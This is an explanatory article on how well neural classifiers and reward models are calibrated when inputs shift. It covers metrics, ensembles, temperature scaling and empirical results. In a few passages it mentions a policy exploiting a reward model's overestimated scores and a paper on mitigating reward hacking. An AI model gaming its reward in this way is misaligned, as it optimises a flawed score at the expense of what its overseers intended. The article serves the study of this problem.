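# Calibration under distribution shift: neural classifiers and reward models

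## What does it mean for a network or a reward model to be calibrated?

A neural network that classifies inputs usually attaches a probability to each prediction, such as a 0.9 probability that a scan shows a tumour. The network is calibrated when these probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence are right. Calibration depends on the inputs as well as the network, and it usually worsens under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data people use it on. A reward model is a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. Reward models face an unusual form of shift because developers train a language model, the policy, to earn high scores. The policy's responses move towards whatever the reward model scores highest, whether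 or not those scores are right.

If a model is calibrated, a developer can use its stated confidence to decide whether to trust a score, ask a human or hold back. Suppose a reward model assigns a probability of 0.9 to response A being better than response B. If predictions made at 0.9 are right 90% of the time, the developer can work out whether a human label is worth its price. If they are right only 76% of the time, the same calculation will be wrong, and the developer can't tell from the model's output.

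Developers already make decisions of this kind. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating how uncertain a reward model's scores are, lists the main ones: penalising uncertain responses during training, filtering them out, and spending the annotation budget where a label would teach the model most. (The budget is a real constraint. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, as Zhou and Biyik point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), and asking a person thousands of such questions often does not scale.)

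### Measuring the gap

Formally, a model that outputs a probability for some event is calibrated if, for every value p, the event happens in a fraction p of the cases that receive that value:

P(event | stated probability = p) = p

Nobody can check this value by value, since a network rarely outputs exactly 0.7312 twice. The usual workaround is to group predictions with similar confidence into bins and compare average confidence with accuracy in each. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by bin size:

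ECE = Σ (bin size / n) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model compares the responses in 100 pairs. It makes 50 predictions at confidence 0.6 and gets 29 right, an accuracy of 0.58. It makes the other 50 at confidence 0.9 and gets 38 right, an accuracy of 0.76. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.08, of which 0.07 comes from the predictions at confidence 0.9.

Because ECE weights each bin by its number of predictions, a large error in a small bin barely affects it. Suppose the model had made 950 predictions at 0.6 and only 50 at 0.9, with the same accuracies. ECE would fall to 0.026, although the confident predictions would be just as badly calibrated as before. An unweighted average over the bins would stay at 0.08. For this reason, *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), which studies reward models that score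 partial chains of reasoning, uses such an average alongside ECE.

A model can also have an ECE of zero and be useless. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) notes that a classifier that returns the overall frequency of each class for every input is likewise perfectly calibrated but uninformative. ECE can give such predictions a perfect score because it is not a proper scoring rule. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting the true probabilities for each case.

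Two common measures are proper. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0). Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the mean of −log of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. On the 100 comparisons above the Brier score is 0.223. Now change the confidences and leave the predictions alone:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
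|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.90 (the original model) | 0.08 | 0.223 |
| 0.58 and 0.76 (each half's true accuracy) | 0 | 0.213 |
| 0.67 throughout (the overall accuracy) | 0 | 0.221 |

ECE cannot distinguish the last two rows, but the Brier score can, because it equals uncertainty (how unpredictable the outcomes are overall) minus resolution (how well the model separates easy cases from hard ones) plus reliability (the squared calibration error). Predicting 0.67 for every case gives zero resolution. The original model scores slightly worse than this constant prediction because its overconfidence raises the Brier score by more than its resolution lowers it.

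Ovadia and colleagues note that the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events and that NLL can put too much weight on extreme probabilities. A mistake at confidence 0.999 has an NLL of 6.9, three times the 2.3 for a mistake at 0.9, whereas the Brier penalty can never exceed 1. All of these measures treat overconfidence and underconfidence alike, which is odd for a reward model, since a policy can exploit scores that are too high but not scores that are too low. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* therefore adds a "Positive Brier" score that counts only the overestimates.

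Each of these numbers is also an average over the inputs used to compute it. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with weather forecasts over sun, rain and snow. One group of days gets the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and another gets (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). If it rains on 20% of the first group and 40% of the second, and the groups are equally large, then it rains on 30% of all the days with a 0.3 chance of rain. The rain forecast is therefore calibrated on average, even though it is wrong for both groups. With only two outcomes, single-class and full-forecast calibration are equivalent because one probability determines the other, but averaging can still hide errors within groups of inputs. For example, at a confidence of 0.8, a reward model might be right on 95% of summaries and 65% of coding answers. It is calibrated on an even mix of the two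 but badly overconfident when used only for code, even though the network is unchanged.

### From scores to probabilities

A reward model outputs scores, and a score of 3.7 is not a probability of anything. The link is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which turns the difference between two scores (the reward margin) into a preference probability. For a prompt x and responses y and y′,

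P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A margin of 0 gives 0.5, a margin of 0.41 gives about 0.6, and a margin of 2.2 gives about 0.9. Put the other way round, the margin is the log-odds of the preference. Training adjusts the network to minimise

L = −average of log σ(r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response))

over the preference data. This is just the NLL of the annotators' choices, so in training the reward model is a binary classifier and calibration makes sense for it in the ordinary way.

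After training, however, most uses of the scores depend only on their order. Best-of-n sampling, for example, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Multiplying every score by ten changes neither the response selected nor the accuracy on any benchmark of pairs, but it turns a confidence of 0.6 into 0.98. (Temperature scaling, a standard repair for classifiers, does the reverse by dividing the margins by a fitted constant.) High accuracy therefore does not establish calibration, although Thies and colleagues found a strong but imperfect correlation between the two across reward models on a popular benchmark.

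Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found a case where calibration improved but accuracy did not. They trained reward models on preference data after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some of the pairs. Accuracy held up well until they had swapped 30–40% of the labels. Meanwhile, the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 and ECE fell, by more than half in one example. Calibration presumably improved because the original models were overconfident and the noise made them less confident.

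### The pair-ordering problem

Preference datasets store each example as a preferred response followed by a rejected one, so people can easily miscalculate ECE by using the probability of the preferred response as the model's confidence. That probability already depends on the label, because the model is right by definition when it is above 0.5 and wrong when it is below. Every bin then has an accuracy of 1 or 0, and a model reaches zero ECE only by outputting probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

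When applied to the 100 comparisons, this mistaken calculation leaves the 29 correct predictions made at confidence 0.6 at 0.6, with an accuracy of 1, but moves the 21 wrong ones to 0.4, with an accuracy of 0. The predictions made at 0.9 split in the same way, into 38 at 0.9 and 12 at 0.1. The resulting ECE is 0.25 instead of 0.08. It would be about 0.25 even if the model were perfectly calibrated, and it would make the model seem to need more confidence.

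Shen and colleagues describe two solutions. The first uses the larger of the two probabilities, max(P, 1 − P), as the confidence. This is the probability of the response the model prefers, so it doesn't depend on the annotator's choice, and it always lies between 0.5 and 1. The second enters each pair twice, once in each order and with opposite labels, and checks how often the first response wins. This turns the 100 comparisons into 200 entries in four equal bins at 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, with gaps of 0.14, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.14, and the ECE is again 0.08. The two methods give the same ECE as long as the bins are symmetric around 0.5.

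*RewardUQ* uses the flipped version, so its plots of accuracy against confidence are symmetric about the middle. Overconfidence appears as a line that is too flat, above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. Flipping also makes the overall frequency exactly one half, so a reward model that gave every response the same score would have an ECE of zero, as in the rain forecaster example.

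### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model can assign a probability of 0.5 to a pair of responses for two different reasons. If annotators split evenly on the pair, the uncertainty is in the outcome itself, and more data won't remove it. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, as when the model has seen nothing like the pair and a few hundred labels would resolve the uncertainty.

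A single network's preference probability cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, but the predictions of several plausible networks can. *RewardUQ* gives the standard decomposition, in which total variance is the variance between the networks' predictions (epistemic) plus the average variance within each prediction (aleatoric). If two networks both output 0.5, the total variance is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric. If one outputs 0.1 and the other 0.9, the average prediction and total variance are the same, but 0.16 of the variance is epistemic and 0.09 is aleatoric. Zhou and Biyik use the analogous calculation with entropy to choose which comparisons to send to an annotator. By that measure, a label provides no information in the first case and about half a bit in the second.

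Researchers can model annotators' disagreement in different ways. *RewardUQ* follows the more common approach, in which the Bradley–Terry formula accounts for all of the randomness in people's choices, so any uncertainty about the scores themselves is epistemic. Other researchers also add random noise to the scores, which makes uncertainty about the scores partly aleatoric.

In practice, the collection of networks is usually an ensemble of reward models that differ in their random seeds or training samples. Ensemble disagreement (the spread of their scores for the same response) serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the definition of epistemic uncertainty as reducible uncertainty, and also argues that disagreement measures the training procedure. If training fully determines the networks' scores, the scores agree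 no matter how much information the networks all lack. If it doesn't, the spread reflects their random initialization, and an optimization setting controls the size of the spread. Real ensembles fall somewhere in between. The argument removes the reason for assuming that disagreement is informative, though it doesn't prove that disagreement is uninformative in any given case.

### Calibration, error tracking and OOD detection

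People often confuse three properties: calibrated preference probabilities; error tracking, where the uncertainty estimate is larger when the score is more wrong; and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means identifying inputs unlike the training data. A model can have any one of these without the others.

Suppose a reward model judges 100 comparisons. Half concern familiar topics but are close calls, and it gets 30 of 50 right. Half concern topics absent from its training data but are easy, and it gets 45 of 50 right. Here are three signals that somebody might attach to those same judgements:

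| Signal | Familiar, hard (30 of 50 right) | Unfamiliar, easy (45 of 50 right) | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence A | 0.75 | 0.75 | Calibration |
| Confidence B | 0.90 | 0.99 | Error tracking |
| Distance from the training data | Low | High | OOD detection |

Confidence A has an ECE of zero, since 75 of the 100 judgements are right, but it doesn't help a developer choose which ones to check. Confidence B has a very poor ECE of 0.195, but a developer who sent the less confident half to human annotators would catch 20 of the 25 errors. The distance signal always identifies the unfamiliar half, but sending that half to annotators would catch only five errors.

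Choosing what to check requires confidence scores that track errors, and deciding whether a check is worth the effort also requires those scores to be calibrated.

This confusion is easy to find in published papers. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on ordinary users' conversations, explains "well-calibrated" as accuracy correlating positively with confidence. Confidence B meets that loose definition, although the paper's experiments do measure ECE. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) remarks that researchers often judge uncertainty estimates by OOD detection alongside calibration, or instead of it. This is reasonable when the inputs have no correct label. If a classifier only knows animals, its accuracy and ECE are undefined on photographs of house numbers, so Ovadia and colleagues can report only whether confidence drops on such inputs.

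There is also direct evidence that a model can have one of these properties without another. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) found that methods built for OOD detection were poorly suited to catching a classifier's mistakes. In *When Active Learning Fails* (2025), raw uncertainty estimates tracked errors on OOD data better than recalibrated ones did, and recalibrating on familiar data could make the tracking worse. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) studied networks that predict the results of an agent's actions. Ensemble disagreement ranked their errors fairly well in situations typical of the task (a correlation of 0.678) but showed no clear relation to error in randomly generated ones (0.027). None of these studies concerns reward models, so they show that such a gap is possible but not how large it is in reward models.

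For a reward model under optimization, error tracking matters most and is the hardest of the three to check. Computing ECE requires only labelled pairs, but checking whether uncertainty rises with the error of a score requires the true score. Since nobody has the true score, experiments substitute a gold reward, usually the score of a larger model. Some work skips the check. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines ensemble spread with annotator disagreement and explicitly assumes that some function of this uncertainty bounds the reward's error. If the assumption holds, penalizing uncertainty protects the policy from bad scores. It fails when all the members of an ensemble make the same error in the same direction, because the spread is then small even though the score is wrong.

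### Preferences fix scores only up to a constant

The spread of scores across an ensemble of reward models can partly reflect arbitrary constants, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the training loss. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes that each reward model can therefore have its own constant C(x) for each prompt x.

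Suppose one reward model in an ensemble scores two responses 2 and 1, and another scores them 12 and 11. Both models give the first response the same one-point advantage, but their raw scores for each response differ by ten points. That gap comes from an arbitrary constant each model acquires in training, so a developer who read it as epistemic uncertainty would be mistaken. Taking the lowest or median score across the ensemble has the same problem, because the result depends on which model's constant is smallest or in the middle.

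Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small penalty to the loss, proportional to (r(x, preferred) + r(x, rejected))², which pulls the mean score of each pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* does the same for its ensembles of small scoring heads and calls the step crucial and often overlooked. Comparing margins across the ensemble avoids the problem because the constant cancels, but there is no margin when a developer wants an uncertainty for a single response. Reward models that learn from labels on individual responses, such as toxicity ratings, do not have the free constant.

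### "Calibrated reward" as a rank

Some papers use "calibrated" in an unrelated sense. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, define the "calibrated reward" of a response as the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that it outscores, with ties counting half. The reference policy is the language model before optimization against the reward model. In practice, they sample 100 responses per prompt and find where the new one would rank among them. The result lies between 0 and 1, keeps the order of the original scores, and does not change under any transformation that preserves that order. It therefore discards the size of the margin between scores, which Bradley–Terry turns into a probability.

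Balashankar and colleagues report that reward models are "typically miscalibrated", by which they mean that scores plotted against ranks deviate from a straight line. A reward model whose preference probabilities were exactly right could still be miscalibrated in this sense. Even a bad response gets a calibrated reward of 1 if the reward model mistakenly scores it above all 100 samples.

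## How much does calibration worsen when the inputs shift?

How much calibration worsens under distribution shift depends on the network, its pretraining (earlier training on a large general dataset) and the shift itself. An ECE of a few hundredths on familiar data often rises to 0.1 or 0.2 on shifted data, and in one experiment below it reached 0.8. Some recent image classifiers instead become better calibrated as their inputs deteriorate.

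### Overconfidence on ordinary test data

Researchers first documented miscalibration without any shift in the inputs. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a 5-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The 5-layer network's confidence was fairly close to its accuracy, with an ECE of 0.049. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy, with an ECE of 0.165. For most of the other networks and datasets they tested, the ECE was between 0.04 and 0.10.

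Their remedy was temperature scaling. A classifier computes one raw score (a logit) for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same constant T first:

confidence = max softmax(z / T)

With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 0.94, and dividing the logits by a temperature of T = 2 lowers it to 0.74. The order of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy doesn't either. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on validation data, which are examples held back from training.

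This one number cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013, and on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) it cut a 152-layer network's from 0.055 to 0.019. A more flexible correction, which fits a whole matrix instead of one constant, overfitted the validation set and left the CIFAR-100 network with a worse ECE than before, 0.255. A single constant could remove most of the error on ordinary test data because most of that error was fairly uniform overconfidence.

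Guo and colleagues assume that the validation and test data come from the same distribution. The temperature T reflects how overconfident the network was on the validation examples, and the method does not adjust it when the inputs change.

### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues dropped that assumption. They trained classifiers on clean data, fitted the temperature on clean data too, and then tested everything on data that they made steadily less like it. They compared seven methods:

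- the plain network;
- the same network with temperature scaling;
- an ensemble of ten networks, with their predictions averaged;
- dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each pass and averages over many passes;
- stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages over samples from it;
- dropout on the last layer only;
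- SVI on the last layer only.

The simplest test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which they rotated or slid sideways. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for every method, but the Brier scores separated them. The temperature-scaled network was well calibrated on ordinary digits, yet under shift nearly every method except the plain network had a better Brier score. SVI was the least accurate method on ordinary digits and the best by a wide margin under heavy shift. (That result didn't generalise. SVI was hard to get working on larger datasets, and on the advertising data below it did so badly that Ovadia and colleagues left it out of the main comparison.)

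Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet. Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each, making 80 corrupted versions of each test set. The table lists quartiles over those versions, so a quarter of them had an ECE above the 75th percentile. The Brier scores here sum the squared errors over all classes, so they can exceed 1.

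| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE (25th / median / 75th) | ImageNet ECE (25th / median / 75th) | CIFAR-10 median Brier | ImageNet median Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.425 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.392 | 0.726 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.299 | 0.667 |
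| Dropout | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.017 / 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.349 | 0.754 |
| SVI | 0.029 / 0.064 / 0.187 | not run | 0.363 | not run |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 / 0.136 / 0.292 | 0.034 / 0.071 / 0.123 | 0.416 | 0.723 |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.058 / 0.135 / 0.275 | 0.065 / 0.106 / 0.148 | 0.431 | 0.766 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling has a lower ECE than the ensemble at the 25th percentile (0.022 against 0.031), a slightly higher one at the median and a much higher one at the 75th percentile (0.180 against 0.110). On ImageNet, the ensemble has the lower ECE at every quartile, and its 75th percentile is lower than the plain network's 25th. The quartiles rank the test sets by ECE rather than by strength of corruption, so they only roughly track the size of the shift, but Ovadia and colleagues' plots by strength show the same pattern.

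Temperature scaling still works better than no scaling in every image column. But when the inputs shift, an ECE of 0.02 on validation data is no assurance of an ECE of 0.02 in use.

On ImageNet, dropout more than halves the plain network's median ECE and still has a worse Brier score, presumably because its resolution is lower.

Averaging helps because networks that make the same predictions on familiar images often make different ones on unfamiliar images. If five networks are each 95% confident but split three to two between two classes, the average confidence in either class is at most 59%. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement at medium or high shift, so size alone doesn't explain the gain. Ensembles kept improving up to 50 members, but five members gave most of the benefit. Five networks need five times as much compute and storage as one.

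### Text, advertisements and inputs with no right answer

For text, Ovadia and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to sort posts from ten internet newsgroups, then gave it posts from ten other newsgroups and sentences from an unrelated corpus. None of these new inputs belonged to any of the ten classes, so they measured entropy instead of ECE. Entropy is zero when one class gets all the probability and highest when every class gets an equal share. Only the ensemble was consistently less certain about posts from the unfamiliar newsgroups. Temperature scaling hardly raised uncertainty on them, and the two last-layer methods made more confident mistakes than the plain network.

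Temperature scaling had its worst result on the advertising data. The task was to predict whether someone would click on an advertisement, using 37 million examples, and the shift replaced categorical features with random tokens at a chosen rate. Temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 without correction to 0.113 and also worsened the Brier score. The ensemble had the best median Brier score, but its ECE of 0.100 was slightly worse than with no correction. Dropout had the lowest ECE, at 0.085.

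The NLL figures look poor, even though those ECEs look tolerable. About a quarter of the examples were clicks, so always predicting a 25% chance of a click would give an NLL of about 0.56. The plain network's median was 0.788 and the temperature-scaled network's was 0.829. Only the ensemble, at 0.552, beat the constant forecast.

The most striking failures came on inputs from classes absent from the training data. After training on digits, most methods assigned high confidence to images from Not-MNIST, a set of letters, although no digit could be the right answer. In a harder test with DNA sequences, the networks learned ten classes of bacteria and then had to classify a mixture of those and 60 others. Even for the best method, the ensemble, fewer than 65% of predictions made with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right.

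Ovadia and colleagues concluded that uncertainty estimates consistently get worse as the inputs shift, regardless of method. That conclusion was fair for the networks they tested, which for images were mostly residual networks of 20 or 50 layers.

### Newer image classifiers

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Expected calibration error (ECE) generally rose with heavier corruption of the ImageNet photographs. It rose more slowly for two newer designs, the Vision Transformer and the MLP-Mixer, which don't use the sliding filters (convolutions) of older image networks. Their calibration worsened slowly enough that their loss of accuracy probably matters more in practice. On clean images, larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones of the same family,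 but for most families the order reversed under strong corruption.

Minderer and colleagues also found that the architectures with the best calibration on clean images were still the best calibrated on shifted ones. This is compatible with the finding by Ovadia and colleagues that better calibration on clean data usually didn't carry over, because that study mainly compared methods applied to the same network rather than different networks. A developer can therefore sensibly choose an architecture by its calibration on clean data, but still has no reason to trust a correction fitted on clean data once the inputs shift.

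EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only family whose ECE fell as the corruption got worse. It was also the only one trained with label smoothing, which replaces the target "100% cat" with something like "95% cat" and spreads the remainder over the classes. This made the network underconfident. Suppose such a network is 86% accurate and 77% confident on average. If blur lowers its accuracy to 74% and its confidence to 71%, the gap shrinks from nine points to three. Its confidence has risen relative to its accuracy, as generally happens under shift, but because it started out underconfident, this reduced the error. Minderer and colleagues argue that this isn't better calibration in general, because the network is set up for a particular amount of shift. After they applied temperature scaling on clean images, calibration worsened with corruption in every family.

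*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones and found that the newer networks' calibration improved when the inputs shifted. On clean ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate but underconfident, with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate, with an ECE of 0.038. On ImageNet-V2, a fresh set of photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, the newer networks' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older networks' rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The newer networks' ECE also fell as artificial corruptions became more severe.

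Temperature scaling can backfire on such networks. For an underconfident network the fitted constant is below 1, so dividing by it raises confidence and removes the cushion that was absorbing the effect of the shift. On clean photographs this works very well, and ConvNeXt's ECE dropped to 0.016. On the two most severe levels of corruption, it left EVA's ECE higher than no scaling would have, by 0.018 and 0.034. (Even after this, the newer networks had lower ECEs under shift than the older ones.)

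The benefit also disappeared in a different domain. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the designs, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, on about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images. Every network's ECE rose along with its error rate, as in the older studies. The researchers take this as evidence that the robustness on ImageNet comes from pretraining on vast amounts of similar data rather than from the architecture.

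Minderer and colleagues had pointed to architecture instead. They pretrained the same residual network on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and its ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. Those figures are for clean ImageNet, so they show that more pretraining images don't improve calibration on familiar data, but pretraining could still help under shift. Neither study settles the matter, and Hekler and colleagues say they did not separate the effects of architecture, pretraining data and training technique.

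Random variation within each bin also pushes ECE upwards, especially when bins are small and accuracy is near 50%. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins. With that many, a perfectly calibrated network whose confidence was always close to 0.5 would show an ECE of about 0.02 on 40,000 clean photographs and about 0.05 on the 7,500 photographs of ImageNet-A, a deliberately difficult set. Since shift lowers accuracy and shifted test sets are often small, a rise of a few hundredths can be partly an artefact. The rises from 0.05 to nearly 0.3 on CIFAR-10 are far too large to be explained by random variation.

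### Scanners, hospitals and cameras

Real changes in data usually differ from the blur that software can conveniently add to photographs. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with more realistic shifts. They trained mammogram classifiers on images from one type of scanner and tested them on images from others. Classifiers for diabetic eye disease were tested on photographs from different countries and equipment, and classifiers for tissue slides were tested on slides from hospitals with different staining. The other tasks covered chest X-rays, wildlife cameras in new places, unfamiliar varieties of animals and objects, and sketches and paintings in place of photographs.

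They trained six architectures from scratch and fine-tuned several foundation models (large networks that others had pretrained on broad collections of images). The fine-tuned classifiers were substantially better calibrated under shift, whichever correction they applied afterwards. The evidence for pretraining is more direct than in the ImageNet studies because they compared Vision Transformers of the same size with and without it. Size didn't account for the improvement. Among the networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated, contrary to what Minderer and colleagues saw under strong corruption.

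Among training methods, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation, a penalty on predictions that put nearly all the probability on one class, gave the best raw probabilities under shift. For networks trained from scratch, the combination had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them its ECE was half that of standard training. Neither technique was as consistent alone. Minderer and colleagues' objection to label smoothing applies here too: both techniques lower confidence everywhere, which helps on shifted data but can leave the network underconfident on familiar data. Roschewitz and colleagues often found that calibration on familiar data did get worse. Once they recalibrated the networks after training, no special training method consistently beat the standard one.

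The correction that helped single classifiers most was surprisingly crude. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the data used for fitting the temperature, and labelled each as equally likely to belong to every class. About one texture for every ten ordinary examples worked well. Plain temperature scaling with these extra images did at least as well as a more elaborate method that its inventors had designed for shift, though again often at the expense of familiar data. (A later section returns to recalibration for shifted data, in the setting of reward models.)

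Ensembles performed as well as they had in 2019. Combining just three classifiers improved calibration under shift, whichever correction was used. Scaling each member before averaging gave lower ECE on shifted data than scaling the average, but scaling the average was often better on unshifted data. Adding the texture images, which were very useful for single classifiers, often made ensembles worse. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models with ordinary temperature scaling applied to each member.

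### Language models

Measurements for language models are newer and narrower, but most resemble the older image results. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, to make decisions. After fine-tuning and temperature scaling, their ECE was 0.02–0.04 on familiar kinds of data and 0.08–0.17 on new domains.

The whole procedure still reduced average ECE on the shifted tests, from 0.289 to 0.087 for the smaller model and from 0.182 to 0.078 for the larger one. Fine-tuning alone reduced it to 0.126 for both.

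The large model was more accurate than the small one but not better calibrated. On customers' questions to a bank, the large model chose the right category 56% of the time and the small one 19%, yet their ECEs were 0.128 and 0.108, a difference within the noise. On financial posts from Twitter, the large model was again more accurate (60% against 38%) but clearly worse calibrated (an ECE of 0.167 against 0.114).

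Corrections fitted on one kind of question can also worsen calibration on another. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted calibrators on some languages, mathematics problems or question-answering sets and tested them on others. Under language shift, its main method had an average ECE of 0.08, against 0.14 for the model's own token probabilities. But a variant that relied on token probabilities, and had a low ECE on familiar data, did worse than the uncorrected probabilities when it was fitted on one mathematics dataset and tested on another. Temperature scaling failed in the same way on the advertising data seven years earlier.

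*CALIBER* (2026) trains language models to state their confidence before and after reasoning about mathematics problems. The training also improved calibration on science questions (GPQA) and trivia questions (TriviaQA), though the stated confidences still deviated visibly from how often the answers were correct.

*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) attaches a small classifier to a video-language model to judge whether the model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The classifier's ECE was 0.10–0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. On that benchmark, the classifier was right 14% of the time with the decision threshold carried over from the familiar data, and 87% of the time with a threshold chosen on the outside benchmark. The two figures add up to about 100%, which suggests that the classifier gave nearly every example the same answer and that the new threshold mostly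 reversed it.

A change in how common each answer is can ruin calibration by itself. Temperature scaling can't repair this, since it leaves accuracy at a fixed threshold unchanged. *Have I Seen Enough?* finds that using labels from the new setting does repair it, but slightly reduces accuracy if the proportions of answers haven't changed. A developer may not know whether they have.

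## Why do networks stay confident on unfamiliar inputs?

Networks stay confident on unfamiliar inputs mainly because ordinary training doesn't discourage it. The loss encourages confidence on the training examples but doesn't constrain it elsewhere, so confidence on an unfamiliar input depends on the architecture and the features the network learned. For one common family of networks, confidence provably approaches 1 far from the training data. That proof doesn't apply to most reward models, but several of the other causes probably do.

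### Training keeps rewarding larger margins

For a two-class classifier, the cross-entropy loss on a training example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the log-odds of the correct class against the other. The loss is 0.127 at a margin of 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. It never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margin long after the network gets the label right. Once a network gets every training label right, doubling all its margins lowers the loss.

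Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, attribute overconfidence to the length of a network's logit vector, which keeps increasing during training. Longer vectors mean higher confidence. Their remedy holds the length constant inside the training loss, so that only the vector's direction can reduce the loss. On common benchmarks, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, the remedy cut the average share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar by up to 42.30%. However, *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024) reports that on one dataset, confidence from networks trained this way was worse than random guessing at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

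The loss is also an average over the training examples, so it does not penalize high confidence on other inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) added such a penalty in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They filled half of each training batch with noise images and trained the network to give every class the same probability on them. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, mean confidence on noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes, and the error rate on ordinary test images stayed at 8.87%.

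But the lower confidence on noise did not carry over to unfamiliar images in general. Mean confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, whose classes differ from the training classes, only fell from 0.764 to 0.761. When Hein and colleagues searched near each noise image for a version that raised confidence, the mean on noise rose back to 0.985. Training against that search as well lowered it to 0.112, but mean confidence on the CIFAR-100 photographs was still 0.764.

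### Confidence along a ray

The main result of Hein and colleagues concerns networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The network's confidence in one of the classes then approaches 1. The theorem needs only a mild condition on the weights, and the argument is short:

1. A ReLU unit is linear on each side of its switching point. The whole network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
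2. These regions are convex, so a straight ray that leaves one can never come back to it. Since there are finitely many, the ray eventually enters a region and stays there for good.
3. In that last region, the logit for class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of the others at a constant rate, and softmax turns an ever-growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

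(The "almost" excludes directions in which two classes tie exactly for the largest slope.)

With two classes, suppose the margin at distance t along the ray is 0.5t. Confidence is then σ(0.5) = 0.62 at t = 1 and σ(5) = 0.99 at t = 10. There is no more evidence for the prediction at t = 10 than at t = 1, and if anything there is less, because the input is further from the training data.

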